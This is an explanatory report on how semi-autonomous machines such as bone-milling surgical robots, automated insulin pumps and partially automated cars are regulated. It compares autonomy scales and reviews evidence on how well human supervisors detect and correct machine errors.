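# Regulating semi-autonomous machines that work under human supervision

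## Machines that act while a person watches

A semi-autonomous system is a machine that does part of a task by itself while a person remains responsible for watching it and stepping in when it errs. Surgeons, people with diabetes and drivers use such machines, and regulators have had to work out who may sell them, who must watch them and who is responsible for the harm they cause. Robots that cut bone in knee replacements are a good first example because the division of work between machine and person is easy to see.

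In a total knee replacement, the surgeon cuts away the worn ends of the thigh bone and shin bone and fixes an implant to each. The cuts need the right depth and angle. On 25 March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the Korean company Curexo to sell CUVIS-joint, a robot that makes these cuts itself. Curexo describes the procedure in a summary published by FDA (2026). Software builds a three-dimensional model of the patient's bones from a CT scan, and the surgeon positions the implant on the model, which determines what bone to remove. In the operating room, in a step called registration, the surgeon records points on the surface of the real bone so that the software can align the model with the patient. An electromechanical arm then mills the bone to the plan, while an optical system tracks markers on the bones in case the leg shifts. The surgeon has a handheld control,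 the pendant, with a stop button that stays in once pressed.

*THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (Liow, Chin and colleagues, 2017) describes the use of the TSolution One, the earlier robot to which Curexo compared its own, at a Singapore hospital. The surgeon starts the arm, which makes every cut on both bones while the surgeon's hands are off the cutter. The surgeon can interrupt it with an override button. The robot follows its planned path and cannot tell one tissue from another, so the surgeon must hold ligaments and other soft tissue out of the cutter's way or stop the machine. The team abandoned the robotic procedure in 10% of their patients. The person who watches the machine and can stop it, whether surgeon, patient, driver or pilot, is the supervisor.

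In knee replacement, the CUVIS-joint robot does the cutting under the surgeon's supervision, whereas with hand-guided robots the surgeon cuts and the arm gives resistance. Park, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Does Resident Rotation Affect the Learning Curve of Active Robotic TKA?*, followed the first 60 operations with CUVIS-joint at a Korean teaching hospital and found 57 of the 60 legs within 3° of neutral alignment. One surgeon did all the operations and there was no comparison group, so the study is evidence that the arrangement works with a practised surgeon, but not that it works better than manual surgery.

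### Sensors, controllers and actuators

Course notes from the University of Illinois define the standard terms of control engineering. Sensors measure the quantity of interest, actuators act on the thing under control, and the controller processes the sensor signals and drives the actuators. The control law is the rule that maps sensor signals to actuator signals. In the knee robot, the sensors include the optical tracker, the actuators are the motors of the arm and the cutter, and the controller is the software between them.

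These parts usually form a feedback loop. The controller reads the sensors and moves the actuators, the movement changes the world, and the sensors pick up the change. Engineers call the loop closed when this cycle is complete and open when, as Caltech's textbook pages put it, the interconnection is broken. A boiler on a timer runs open loop, since it heats for an hour whatever the room temperature. A thermostat closes the loop by switching the boiler on and off according to that temperature.

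James Watt's governor of 1788, which kept a steam engine at a nearly constant speed, had one of the simplest control laws there is:

u = K × (r − y)

Here r is the speed the operator wants, y is the engine's actual speed, and u is how far the steam valve opens beyond its usual setting. K sets how strongly the valve responds. If the engine runs slow, r − y is positive and more steam goes in. The engine drifts if K is too small, and can overshoot and swing back and forth if K is too large. Much of control engineering is about showing that a given loop will settle down.

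A loop corrects only the errors that its sensors can pick up. Cosendey, Stanovici and colleagues (2021), in *Bone Cuts Accuracy of a System for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, had three surgeons of very different experience each use the TSolution One on ten artificial knees. No cut was off by as much as 3 mm or 3°, which is the usual threshold for a bad one. But the thigh-bone cuts lay too high by a median of 1.6 mm, with little scatter around that figure, and the results also differed slightly from surgeon to surgeon. The researchers think the differences between surgeons probably came from the registration points, which each surgeon records by hand. If those points are a little off, the arm will mill very precisely to a slightly wrong place, and nothing in the loop will object. (Artificial knees also have no ligaments to protect, so this was a test of the arm more than of the whole operation.)

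### Written rules and learned ones

For most of the history of these machines, engineers wrote the control law. Robodoc, an early surgical robot first used on people in 1992, is unusually well documented, and *ROBODOC® System* (Jung, 2016) collects its safety rules from the published papers. A sensor measures the force on the cutter. Above 1.5 kilograms of force, the robot halts and the cutter turns off. Above 3 kilograms, both the robot and the cutter lose power. The software also checks that the tip of the cutter stays inside a permitted volume, with a 3 mm margin. Engineers derived that volume from the shape of the implant and kept it independent of the file that holds the cutting path, so a mistake in the path does not carry over into the check. A speed limiter keeps the arm slow and weak so that staff should be able to stop it before it does harm.

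This is a programmed controller, which means engineers wrote its rules and other people can check them line by line. A reviewer can ask why the limit is 1.5 kilograms and not 2, and a technician can press on the cutter to see whether the arm halts. The engineers may still have left something out, as the robot's inability to detect soft tissue shows, but a careful reader can find the omission.

A learned controller sits in the same place in the loop, but its control law comes from data. Engineers collect examples of the behaviour they want, or define a way to score it, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a flexible formula, usually a neural network, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody can read the result the way one reads Robodoc's force limits, because it may contain millions of numbers, and a reviewer could not point to any line among them as the rule for stopping,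 so people learn what such a controller does mainly by trying it.

Engineers accept this because the rules for some tasks are hard to write. Nobody has good rules for recognising a surgical instrument on video from every angle, half hidden and under changing light. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a talk by an official of the FDA's surgical devices office, gives the example of Moon Surgical's Maestro system. Machine-learning algorithms recognise and track the instruments in the camera's view, and the system automatically moves the camera to keep the chosen instrument centred. The stakes are modest because a mistake gives the surgeon a bad view, which the surgeon sees at once. The knee robot has a similar gap with higher stakes. Liow and colleagues wanted future versions to detect soft tissue, and a rule for spotting a ligament in a wet, bloody wound would be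 just as hard to write.

Machines often combine programmed and learned parts. A neural network may find an object while a few lines of ordinary code turn the object's position into movement. Calling a whole machine "programmed" or "learned" is therefore a simplification, and it matters a good deal which parts of the control loop are learned.

### An insulin pump and a car

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so they need a steady background dose and extra doses for meals and high readings. Too much insulin is dangerous within hours. An automated system connects a glucose sensor to a pump through software that FDA calls an interoperable automated glycemic controller. One such controller, Tandem's Control-IQ, predicts the wearer's glucose 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the background dose every five minutes, according to a summary of its FDA file by Innolitics (2019). It also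 gives correction doses by itself. The Tidepool Loop app works in nearly the same way, but according to ACP's *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023), it delivers a correction only after the user confirms it. The supervisor is the patient or a parent, since one of these controllers is available to children from age two. Unlike a surgeon watching a bone mill, these supervisors go to school, work and sleep while the machine runs.

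The third case is the car that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver must supervise constantly and be ready to take over at any moment. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 overview from the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, calls this partial driving automation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, also holds the driver responsible. Its notice on an investigation into Tesla's "FSD (Supervised)", reproduced on the Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3* page, says the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic laws. However, NHTSA opened that investigation because the system itself was making manoeuvres that broke those laws. In a separate letter, NHTSA pointed out that Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep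 their hands on the wheel, and asked the company to reconcile this with its conflicting public statements.

A bone mill needs watching for minutes, in a room full of trained people, while a car may need watching for hours by someone with no training beyond a driving licence. The NTSB has investigated crashes of cars that drive under human supervision since a fatal one in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and concluded that drivers can stop paying attention for long periods.

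All these machines come with operating conditions, meaning the tasks, places, patients or weather for which they may act by themselves. CUVIS-joint may prepare the two bone ends only in first-time knee replacements that use the United U2 implant. An insulin controller needs fresh glucose readings, and in the Omnipod 5 system the software enforces this condition. According to its FDA file, hosted by Innolitics, the system gives no more than a preprogrammed background dose after 20 minutes without sensor data, and resumes full automatic dosing when a valid reading arrives. Cars are less strictly limited. In 2017 the NTSB asked several carmakers to confine their automation to the conditions they had designed it for, and asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying that they had. Both recommendations were still open in April 2026. Where a carmaker has built no such limit, the driver must know when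 the system should be off.

### Four instruments

Societies regulate these machines with four main instruments. One is permission before use, which is meant to keep a machine off the market until its maker has given reasons to think it is safe enough. In the United States, the FDA grants this permission for medical devices, often by comparing the new device with an older one. In the European Union, private certifiers called "notified bodies" assess most devices that carry more than minimal risk, and national governments supervise them. Cars need official approval before sale in Europe, whereas in the United States NHTSA writes the safety standards and manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

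The surgeon, patient or driver supervises the machine during use to catch errors as they happen, following the manufacturer's instructions.

Regulators use reports of harm to find faults that testing missed. In its letter, the FDA reminds Curexo that it must report adverse events, meaning deaths, injuries and malfunctions connected with a device, whether or not the device caused them. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, explains that NHTSA has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes since June 2021, and that the order covers partial automation as well as driverless cars. Such reports can prompt an investigation. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* describes nine incidents, one of them fatal, that the agency thought might all involve a failure to detect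 glare, dust and other things that blind the cameras.

Lawsuits compensate people injured by machines and make whoever was careless pay. In the United States, state courts hear most of these cases, although federal law sometimes bars the claim.

Regulatory instruments depend on one another. The FDA cleared CUVIS-joint as a tool that works "under the direction of the surgeon", so it assumed that a surgeon would supervise the machine. If the surgeon stops paying attention, the machine is no longer operating under quite the same conditions that the FDA assessed.

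These regulatory practices developed around machines that follow written rules under the supervision of an attentive person. The car crashes suggest that the assumption of attentiveness was shaky even before machine learning was introduced. Written rules may matter less than they seem to. Much of Curexo's evidence came from tests of cutting accuracy, cadaver tests and usability tests, along with a review of published clinical studies, and people can test a machine without being able to read its rules. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try, and Robodoc's force limits let a reviewer reason about the rest.

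Machines are taking over more of the task. Fierce Biotech's *Zimmer Biomet inks $177M deal for Monogram and its hands-free orthopedic robot* reports that Monogram, which already had US clearance for a semi-autonomous knee system, obtained permission in India to try a hands-free saw on patients and planned a fully autonomous version with the surgeon at a foot pedal. The FDA scheduled a public workshop for 2 and 3 December 2026, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), to hear from manufacturers, clinicians and patients about such robots. Nobody has settled which of the four instruments still work when the saw follows rules that no person wrote.

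## Degrees of autonomy and how they are assigned

Robots have milled bone under surgeons' supervision since 1992, but published ratings of their autonomy still range from "no autonomy" to "fully autonomous". The raters broadly agree about what the machines do but define autonomy differently. A regulator who wants stricter rules for more autonomous machines therefore has to settle on a definition first.

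### What counts as autonomy

The International Electrotechnical Commission, which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, took the definition of autonomy in its technical report on medical equipment, TR 60601-4-1 (IEC, 2017), from robotics: the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". Even a thermostat has a little autonomy under this definition. The working group concluded that every medical robot has some degree of autonomy, but that plenty of devices with some autonomy are not robots. One of its worked examples is the external defibrillator, including the automated kind that bystanders use, which analyses the heart rhythm and works out whether to give a shock.

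Other writers use the word more narrowly. *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, by Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, separates automatic machines from autonomous ones. An automatic machine behaves predictably and adjusts only slightly to its surroundings, so it fails when conditions change a lot. An autonomous machine can cope with a large change by making a new plan. The knee robot is automatic in this sense, because it follows its planned path and cannot work out another if a ligament lies in the way. Under IEC's definition the same robot has considerable autonomy, since it mills the bone without anyone holding the cutter. The broader definition is more useful for safety rules, because a machine that carries out a plan in the wrong place can injure a patient as badly as one that made the plan itself.

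Remote operation is separate from autonomy. With the da Vinci system, the most successful robot for keyhole surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and the instruments inside the patient copy the surgeon's hand movements. Moving the console to another city would not make the robot more autonomous, because a person would still decide every movement. Distance can be a reason to add autonomy, though, and Attanasio and colleagues mention that a robot might have to cope by itself with delays and interruptions in the connection. Some machines combine remote operation with some autonomy. With the CorPath GRX, a cardiologist uses a joystick at a separate workstation to steer wires and catheters through blood vessels, and the robot adds a few automated movements, such as rotating the guidewire as the cardiologist pulls it back.

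### The surgical scale and the driving scale

The usual scale of autonomy for surgical robots comes from *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), an editorial in *Science Robotics*. Cars had defined levels of automation and medical robots had none, so the editorial proposed six levels to start a discussion. It based them on J3016, a standard that the engineering society SAE International first published in 2014.

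| Level | Surgical robots (Yang and colleagues) | Cars (SAE J3016) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy: the robot follows the user's commands | The driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking |
| 1 | Robot assistance: the surgeon keeps continuous control and the robot guides or steadies | The system either steers or controls speed |
| 2 | Task autonomy: the surgeon starts a specific task and the robot carries it out | The system steers and controls speed while the driver watches constantly |
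| 3 | Conditional autonomy: the robot generates strategies and the surgeon selects or approves one | The system drives within its operating conditions, and the driver takes over on request |
| 4 | High autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The system drives within its operating conditions and can reach a safe stop without the driver |
| 5 | Full autonomy: the robot needs no human | The system drives wherever a human driver could |

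The driving and surgical scales use similar numbers to measure different things. Attanasio and colleagues nevertheless compare the fields by number. Driving had reached level 3 and was approaching 4, they wrote, while commercial surgical robots were still at 0. On the driving scale the big step is between levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system. On the surgical scale a doctor supervises through level 4, and the steps up to that level concern who makes the plan. Tesla's "FSD (Supervised)" chooses its own turns and lane changes while the driver watches, so it is at level 2 on the driving scale. A surgical robot that chose its own manoeuvres while a surgeon watched would be at or near level 4 on the surgical scale.

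The surgical scale is also inconsistent between levels 3 and 4. Yang and colleagues write that a level 3 robot can perform its task without close oversight, yet they compare a level 4 robot to a trainee surgeon who operates under a senior one. Read literally, this means the more autonomous robot gets more supervision. One of their level 3 examples is a powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts by itself, without the wearer approving a strategy at each step. The scale combines how much the machine decides with how closely someone watches it, and the two do not always change together.

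### Scoring four functions separately

The alternative in IEC's report splits a task into four functions that a person or machine has to perform: generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring what happens. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, describe the scale from 0 to 5 as a simplification of this scheme.

Simplifying degrees of autonomy can hide important differences between systems, as two insulin systems show. Control-IQ selects and gives correction doses by itself, while Tidepool Loop leaves the selection to the user, who must confirm the doses. Their other functions are much the same, so a parent choosing between them would want to know about this difference.

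For a knee robot, the surgeon and the planning software generate the plan together, the surgeon selects it, and the arm executes it. The robot and the surgeon share the monitoring, with the robot tracking the bone and the surgeon watching the soft tissue. In a car under partial automation, the system generates, selects and executes actions while the driver monitors. Even if each of these four functions belonged wholly to the person or the machine, there would be sixteen possible arrangements, too many for six levels to distinguish.

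IEC offers three methods for turning the functions into a rating: descriptive, binary and weighted. Chinzei (2019), in *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77*, notes that the report has no way of converting ratings between methods, so two manufacturers could rate the same machine differently and have no common figure to compare. They could also leave it unrated, since a technical report is only guidance. Chinzei led the project for the first international safety standard written specifically for surgical robots, which many countries were likely to make mandatory. That standard has no requirements specific to robots with some autonomy. Chinzei thought the field needed more experience first. IEC is now working on a replacement for TR 60601-4-1. The replacement uses the phrase "level of autonomy" and extends the guidance to medical software, so it should be usable for insulin apps as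 well as robots.

### How many robots are at each level

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 records from FDA databases and found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. On their version of the surgical autonomy scale, 42 robots were at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. Of the 49, 44 came through the 510(k) route, by comparison with an older device, and five through De Novo, the route for new kinds of device.

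Only 19 of the robots had clinical data in their files. These were all three robots at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1, so the more autonomous robots had more often been tested on patients. Two companies had reported using machine learning to the FDA, for supporting tasks such as controlling the camera or helping with registration. Another three advertised machine learning on their websites but had not mentioned it in their FDA summaries.

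This is a count of designs, not operations. The da Vinci system is one of the 49 entries, although Nagy and Haidegger report almost 7,000 installed machines and more than 10 million procedures by 2022. Robots above level 1 make up a seventh of the designs but probably perform a far smaller share of the surgery.

Lee and colleagues put most robots at level 1, while Attanasio and colleagues put most commercial robots at level 0, though both groups are largely describing the same machines. Lee and colleagues count remote control and hand tremor filtering as assistance, and keep level 0 for surgery without a robot.

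Some of the ratings are debatable. One researcher assigned them from FDA documents and company websites, giving each robot the level of its most autonomous feature. The Senhance system is rated level 2, and its listed features include automated camera control, although the surgeon moves the instruments. ThinkSurgical's TMINI is also rated level 2. It is a handheld tool that corrects for the surgeon's hand movements, which sounds much like level 1, guidance under continuous control. Attanasio and colleagues discuss the maker of CorPath under level 1, whereas Lee and colleagues rate the robot level 2. With only seven robots above level 1, a few such decisions noticeably change the distribution.

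The count ends in December 2023. The FDA has since cleared more bone-cutting robots, including CUVIS-joint, but *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a later review, still uses the same count.

### Bone mills and eye lasers

Lee and colleagues place three robots at level 3, including the TSolution One, the bone mill that Curexo used as its point of comparison. It is there because its planning software designs a procedure for the individual patient, which the surgeon approves or revises before the robot carries it out. However, under the definition they use, a level 3 robot also constantly monitors the surgical site and updates its strategy. The TSolution One keeps to its planned path, so it meets the planning part of the definition much better than the monitoring part.

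Dentists use a similar robot to drill the jawbone for an implant. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (Jorba‐Garcia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2017 scale and gives the most independent of these robots level 2. Once the clinician has defined the way in and out, such a robot can reach the site and prepare the hole by itself under continuous supervision. The paper classes drilling to an approved plan as a task. The same reasoning would apply to cutting a knee, which would move the TSolution One down to level 2.

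Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, instead put bone milling at level 4, alongside laser eye surgery. In the eye operation, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine. The lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. Gumbs and colleagues grant that this autonomy is programmed, not learned, but they assign level 4 because the machine alters the tissue rather than the surgeon's hand.

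That test is too easy to pass, because even Yang and colleagues' example of level 2, a robot that sews a row of stitches where the surgeon has told it to, alters tissue. Level 4 on their scale requires medical decisions, and a laser that runs the surgeon's parameters makes none. The 2017 definitions therefore support level 2 for the eye laser, and level 2 or 3 for the bone mill, depending on how much of the planning is attributed to its software. Gumbs and colleagues make a stronger case for the pacemaker, which they place at level 5 "in all but name" because it senses, decides and acts for years with no clinician in the loop. Lee and colleagues' criteria excluded pacemakers and the radiosurgery machines that Gumbs and colleagues also cite, because they counted only robots that work with surgical instruments inside the body.

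Some papers add to the confusion by using autonomy labels loosely. A table of milestones in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* puts Robodoc at level 0 in 1992 and level 2 in 2000, and its successor, the TSolution, at level 3 in 2012. *Orthopedic surgical robotic systems in knee arthroplasty* calls Robodoc "fully autonomous" but, in the same passage, describes the surgeon pressing the emergency stop if something unexpected happens.

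For years the FDA held that none of these machines had any autonomy. Lee and colleagues report that since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to "surgical robots", on the grounds that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control. That description fits da Vinci but is hard to reconcile with the TSolution One, which the FDA first cleared in 2015 and which cuts while the surgeon's hands are off the cutter. The agency's language has since changed. It named autonomous capabilities in the title of its December 2026 workshop on robots, and in 2026 it proposed a scheme that sorts devices by risk on two axes.

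### Why a higher level need not mean more risk

A higher degree of autonomy does not necessarily mean a higher risk, nor a lower degree a lower one. Chinzei considers this one of the most important messages of IEC's report. Yang and colleagues expected the risk of a harmful malfunction to increase as human oversight decreased, which is plausible if everything else stays the same, but other factors usually change too. The IEC report includes a lower overall risk among the possible reasons for giving a device more autonomy, along with faster reactions and more consistent procedures. For example, most bystanders cannot read a heart rhythm and would do worse without a defibrillator that interprets it for them.

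Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and severity has little to do with who is in control. CorPath, at level 2, works in the coronary arteries, where a guidewire that punctures the vessel wall can kill the patient. The ARTAS iX, at level 3, harvests hair follicles from the scalp for transplanting. It tracks each follicle, adjusts when the patient moves and proposes which follicles to take, so it decides more than CorPath does. If it decides badly, the patient loses some grafts or is left with some small scars. A regulator who went by level alone would scrutinize the ARTAS iX more closely. Lee and colleagues, who assigned both levels, say that risk depends on the procedure.

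Chinzei reports that autonomy can add new ways of getting into a hazardous situation, but no new kind of hazard (a cutter is equally sharp whoever or whatever controls it). The main worry is that a person who is no longer doing the work loses track of what is going on. Aviation has already had fatal accidents of this kind, and Chinzei expected that medical devices could too.

Nagy and Haidegger try to repair the autonomy scale by adding two more scales, each from 1 to 5, for the difficulty of the surroundings and of the task. Rigid bone scores 3 as an environment, and living tissue that moves and changes shape scores 5. Among tasks, clearing away damaged tissue scores 3, suturing 4 and stopping a sudden bleed 5. A bone mill and a robot that sews up bowel score very differently on these scales even when both are at level 2 for autonomy, which matches what engineers know about soft tissue.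 But difficulty mostly affects how often a robot will fail and does not determine how much a failure would hurt the patient.

### A level describes what the maker intends

A robot's level of autonomy is based on the intended use its manufacturer declares, which covers the task, the patients, and what the surgeon or driver is supposed to do. IEC's guidance on managing the risks of autonomy starts from this declared use. J3016 likewise treats a driving system's level as its designer's intention, and has no test to measure the level on the road. Lee and colleagues had to work from documents because watching a robot work does not reveal its level.

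A machine's level therefore doesn't depend on how well it performs. A level 2 car, which its driver is supposed to supervise, remains at level 2 even if it runs red lights or the driver stops looking. While the driver isn't looking, nobody performs monitoring, the fourth of IEC's functions, although it is still formally assigned to the driver.

Two recent reviews recommend that manufacturers and hospitals declare more than a numbered level of autonomy. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting separately what the robot does, what the software recommends, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who can override it and remains accountable. *The robotic PIANO* recommends declaring each automated function's operating conditions, known ways of failing, plan for handing over to a person, and the name of whoever is responsible for supervising it. These declarations are easier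 to check than a level because an investigator can compare them with what happened in a particular operation. However, assigning the job of monitoring to a surgeon or driver on a form does not show that a person can do it.

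## What a human supervisor can and cannot catch

To prevent harm, a supervisor must notice that the machine is making an error, understand the error well enough to choose a response, have the authority and physical means to stop or correct the machine, and do all of this before anyone is hurt. If any one of these conditions is not met, the supervisor will not prevent the harm.

A surgeon watching a bone mill can catch some errors but not others. If the cutter moves towards a ligament, the surgeon can see it, knows what it means, and has some time to press the stop button because the arm moves slowly. But if the registration points were misplaced, the surgeon could watch the whole cut and see no reason to stop it.

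With an insulin pump, the supervisor usually has time to act on an error but may not notice it. Too much insulin takes time to lower blood sugar to a dangerous level, and the wearer can eat something sweet in the meantime. But nobody can take insulin back out of the body, and for about a third of the day the wearer is asleep and depends on an alarm. The wearer is usually not a clinician either. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA has suggested that patients may be less able than clinicians to recognise an error, and that functions aimed at patients may therefore need stronger controls. FDA was writing about devices built on generative AI, but the reasoning applies equally to a parent who supervises a small child's pump.

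### The time condition

The requirement about time is an inequality:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The time a supervisor has to intervene starts running when the machine begins to fail, even if nobody has noticed. For example, the system driving a car at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) might fail to react to a stopped lorry. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to notice, decide and reach the brake, the car travels 69 metres in that time. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so hard braking at 7 m/s² takes another 55 metres, for a total of about 125 metres. If the failure begins only 100 metres from the lorry, the car hits it at about 67 km/h.

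Supervising a car can also delay braking. A person driving by hand brakes on seeing a lorry ahead, but a supervisor may reasonably wait, while the car keeps moving, to see whether it will brake by itself, as it has every other time.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control from cars that ask them to. The figure of 2.5 seconds looks about right as an average, since drivers in one compilation of 520 cases took 2.72 seconds on average. But the averages of the individual studies in that compilation range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and at 100 km/h a car covers 550 metres in 19.79 seconds. Another data set, of 1,143 cases from four manufacturers, averages only 1.14 seconds. The distributions usually have a long tail of slow drivers, so a designer who allows for the average driver leaves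 many drivers without enough time. Very early warnings do not solve this, because drivers can mistake them for false alarms.

These figures overstate how well a person can supervise a partly automated car, because they count from the moment the car requests a takeover, and a car that has not detected its own error makes no request. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, took two such cars to a test track in Chengdu and recreated the conditions of two real accidents, a sharp curve and a stationary obstacle. Neither car requested a takeover. At 60 km/h both cars failed to recognise an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone and a cardboard box, and gave no warning. When the cars drifted out of a fast curve, the lane-departure warning came at most 0.8 seconds before the wheel reached the line, and the lane-keeping function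 switched off at the same moment.

Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 1.87 seconds to take over the steering and 4.12 seconds when they have to brake. Those minimums are rough. The 4.12 seconds, for instance, is the 2.72-second average from other researchers' studies plus the 1.40 seconds that remained, on average, when the test drivers stepped in. The test drivers were also young, experienced and fully briefed about what would happen. Even so, half a second is clearly too short, so on those curves supervision can work only if the driver is already watching the road and does not rely on the warning.

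### How a better machine can make a worse pair

The harm that gets past a supervisor depends on both partners:

harm rate = error rate × (1 − probability that the supervisor catches the error)

Suppose a machine makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 99% of them. The pair then does harm once in 100,000 hours. Now suppose engineers improve the machine until it errs once in 10,000 hours, and the supervisor, who hardly ever sees an error any more, catches only 80%. The pair does harm once in 50,000 hours. The machine has become ten times better and the pair twice as dangerous. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from any real device.)

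The result depends on how far the supervisor's performance falls. If the supervisor caught 90% of the machine's errors, the improved machine would cause as much harm as the old one, and at 95% it would cause half as much. This is no general reason to prefer worse machines, but a regulator who knows only a machine's error rate cannot work out how much harm to expect.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the performance of people who supervise automated industrial plants is likely to decline. Designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operator to watch the system and do the tasks they could not automate. Experiments had already shown that even a motivated person cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Skills also fade without practice, so an operator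 who seldom takes over will be clumsy when it is necessary, which is likely to be when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

The formula leaves out the harm a supervisor can cause by stepping in when the machine was right. In an August 2026 talk on the risks of autonomous devices, the FDA official Agler listed this problem as "automation rejection", in which users distrust a machine's actions and lose the benefit of them.

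### What drivers do while the car drives

Bainbridge wrote about control room operators who supervise automated systems. Partially automated cars have since given the same job to millions of drivers with no training for it, and researchers have filmed them doing it.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, lent 2017 Volvo S90 cars to 29 drivers around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance while the driver holds the wheel. Analysts coded the video for tasks that occupy the eyes and hands, such as handling a phone or eating. All three groups of drivers did more of this with Pilot Assist on than when driving by hand. In two groups the distraction increased in the second half of the month, as one would expect of people getting used to a machine that works. The remaining group, recruited from people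 who drove a lot on highways, was distracted from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) puts the figure at more than 30% of the time that Pilot Assist was on. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research body funded by American insurers, and it ran the study with MIT.)

Each driver first had about 90 minutes of training. It emphasized the system's limits for the two groups that gradually became distracted, and the system's benefits for the group that was distracted throughout. The groups also differed in their software and driving habits, so the contrast is weak evidence about the effect of the training, but learning about the limits clearly did not keep the first two groups from becoming distracted.

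In a companion study described on the same IIHS page, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot checked attention through a steering wheel sensor that registered turning force. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the system showed a reminder, then sounded a series of louder alarms, and finally slowed the car to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Over some 12,000 miles the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Between the first and the fourth week, the rate of warnings that escalated fell by 64%, while the rate of first reminders rose by 26%. The drivers had learned when to nudge the wheel to silence the reminder and go back to what they were doing, and they looked away from the road more often than before in the seconds around each reminder.

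About half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. The sensor measured turning force, which is only loosely related to attention, so the system warned some drivers who were complying and did not warn others who were not watching the road.

Both studies used small samples and old cars. The AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) notes that most earlier research used the first versions of these systems, sometimes with drivers who were new to the car. Newer cars often have a camera that monitors the driver's face. Still, both studies found that drivers adapted to the machine within a month, and nothing about newer hardware makes people less likely to adapt.

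Crash records are consistent with this picture. IIHS studied BMW and Nissan cars that had been on the road for several years and found that partial automation added no safety benefit beyond that of features such as automatic emergency braking. Drivers watching the road less could have offset the benefit of good automated steering, but other explanations are possible.

### Doctors and wrong advice

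The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It leads people to overlook problems because the machine did not flag them, as when a driver looks at a phone because the car has given no warning. It also leads people to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. Medicine has produced the best experiments on wrong advice, because researchers can deliberately show doctors a false answer and measure how they respond.

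The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best known of these experiments in detail. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, though they would have read most of them correctly by themselves.

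The bias may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Doctors did worse when the advice was inaccurate, whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on 259 American clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician read real cases of patients admitted with acute breathing failure and decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. On the hard cases, clinicians working alone made the right decision 62% of the time. When the machine showed them a wrong prediction, they were right 50% of the time. The drop is much smaller than in the mammogram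 experiment, perhaps because the clinicians could check the machine's score against the patient's whole file, or because their accuracy was already low and had less room to fall.

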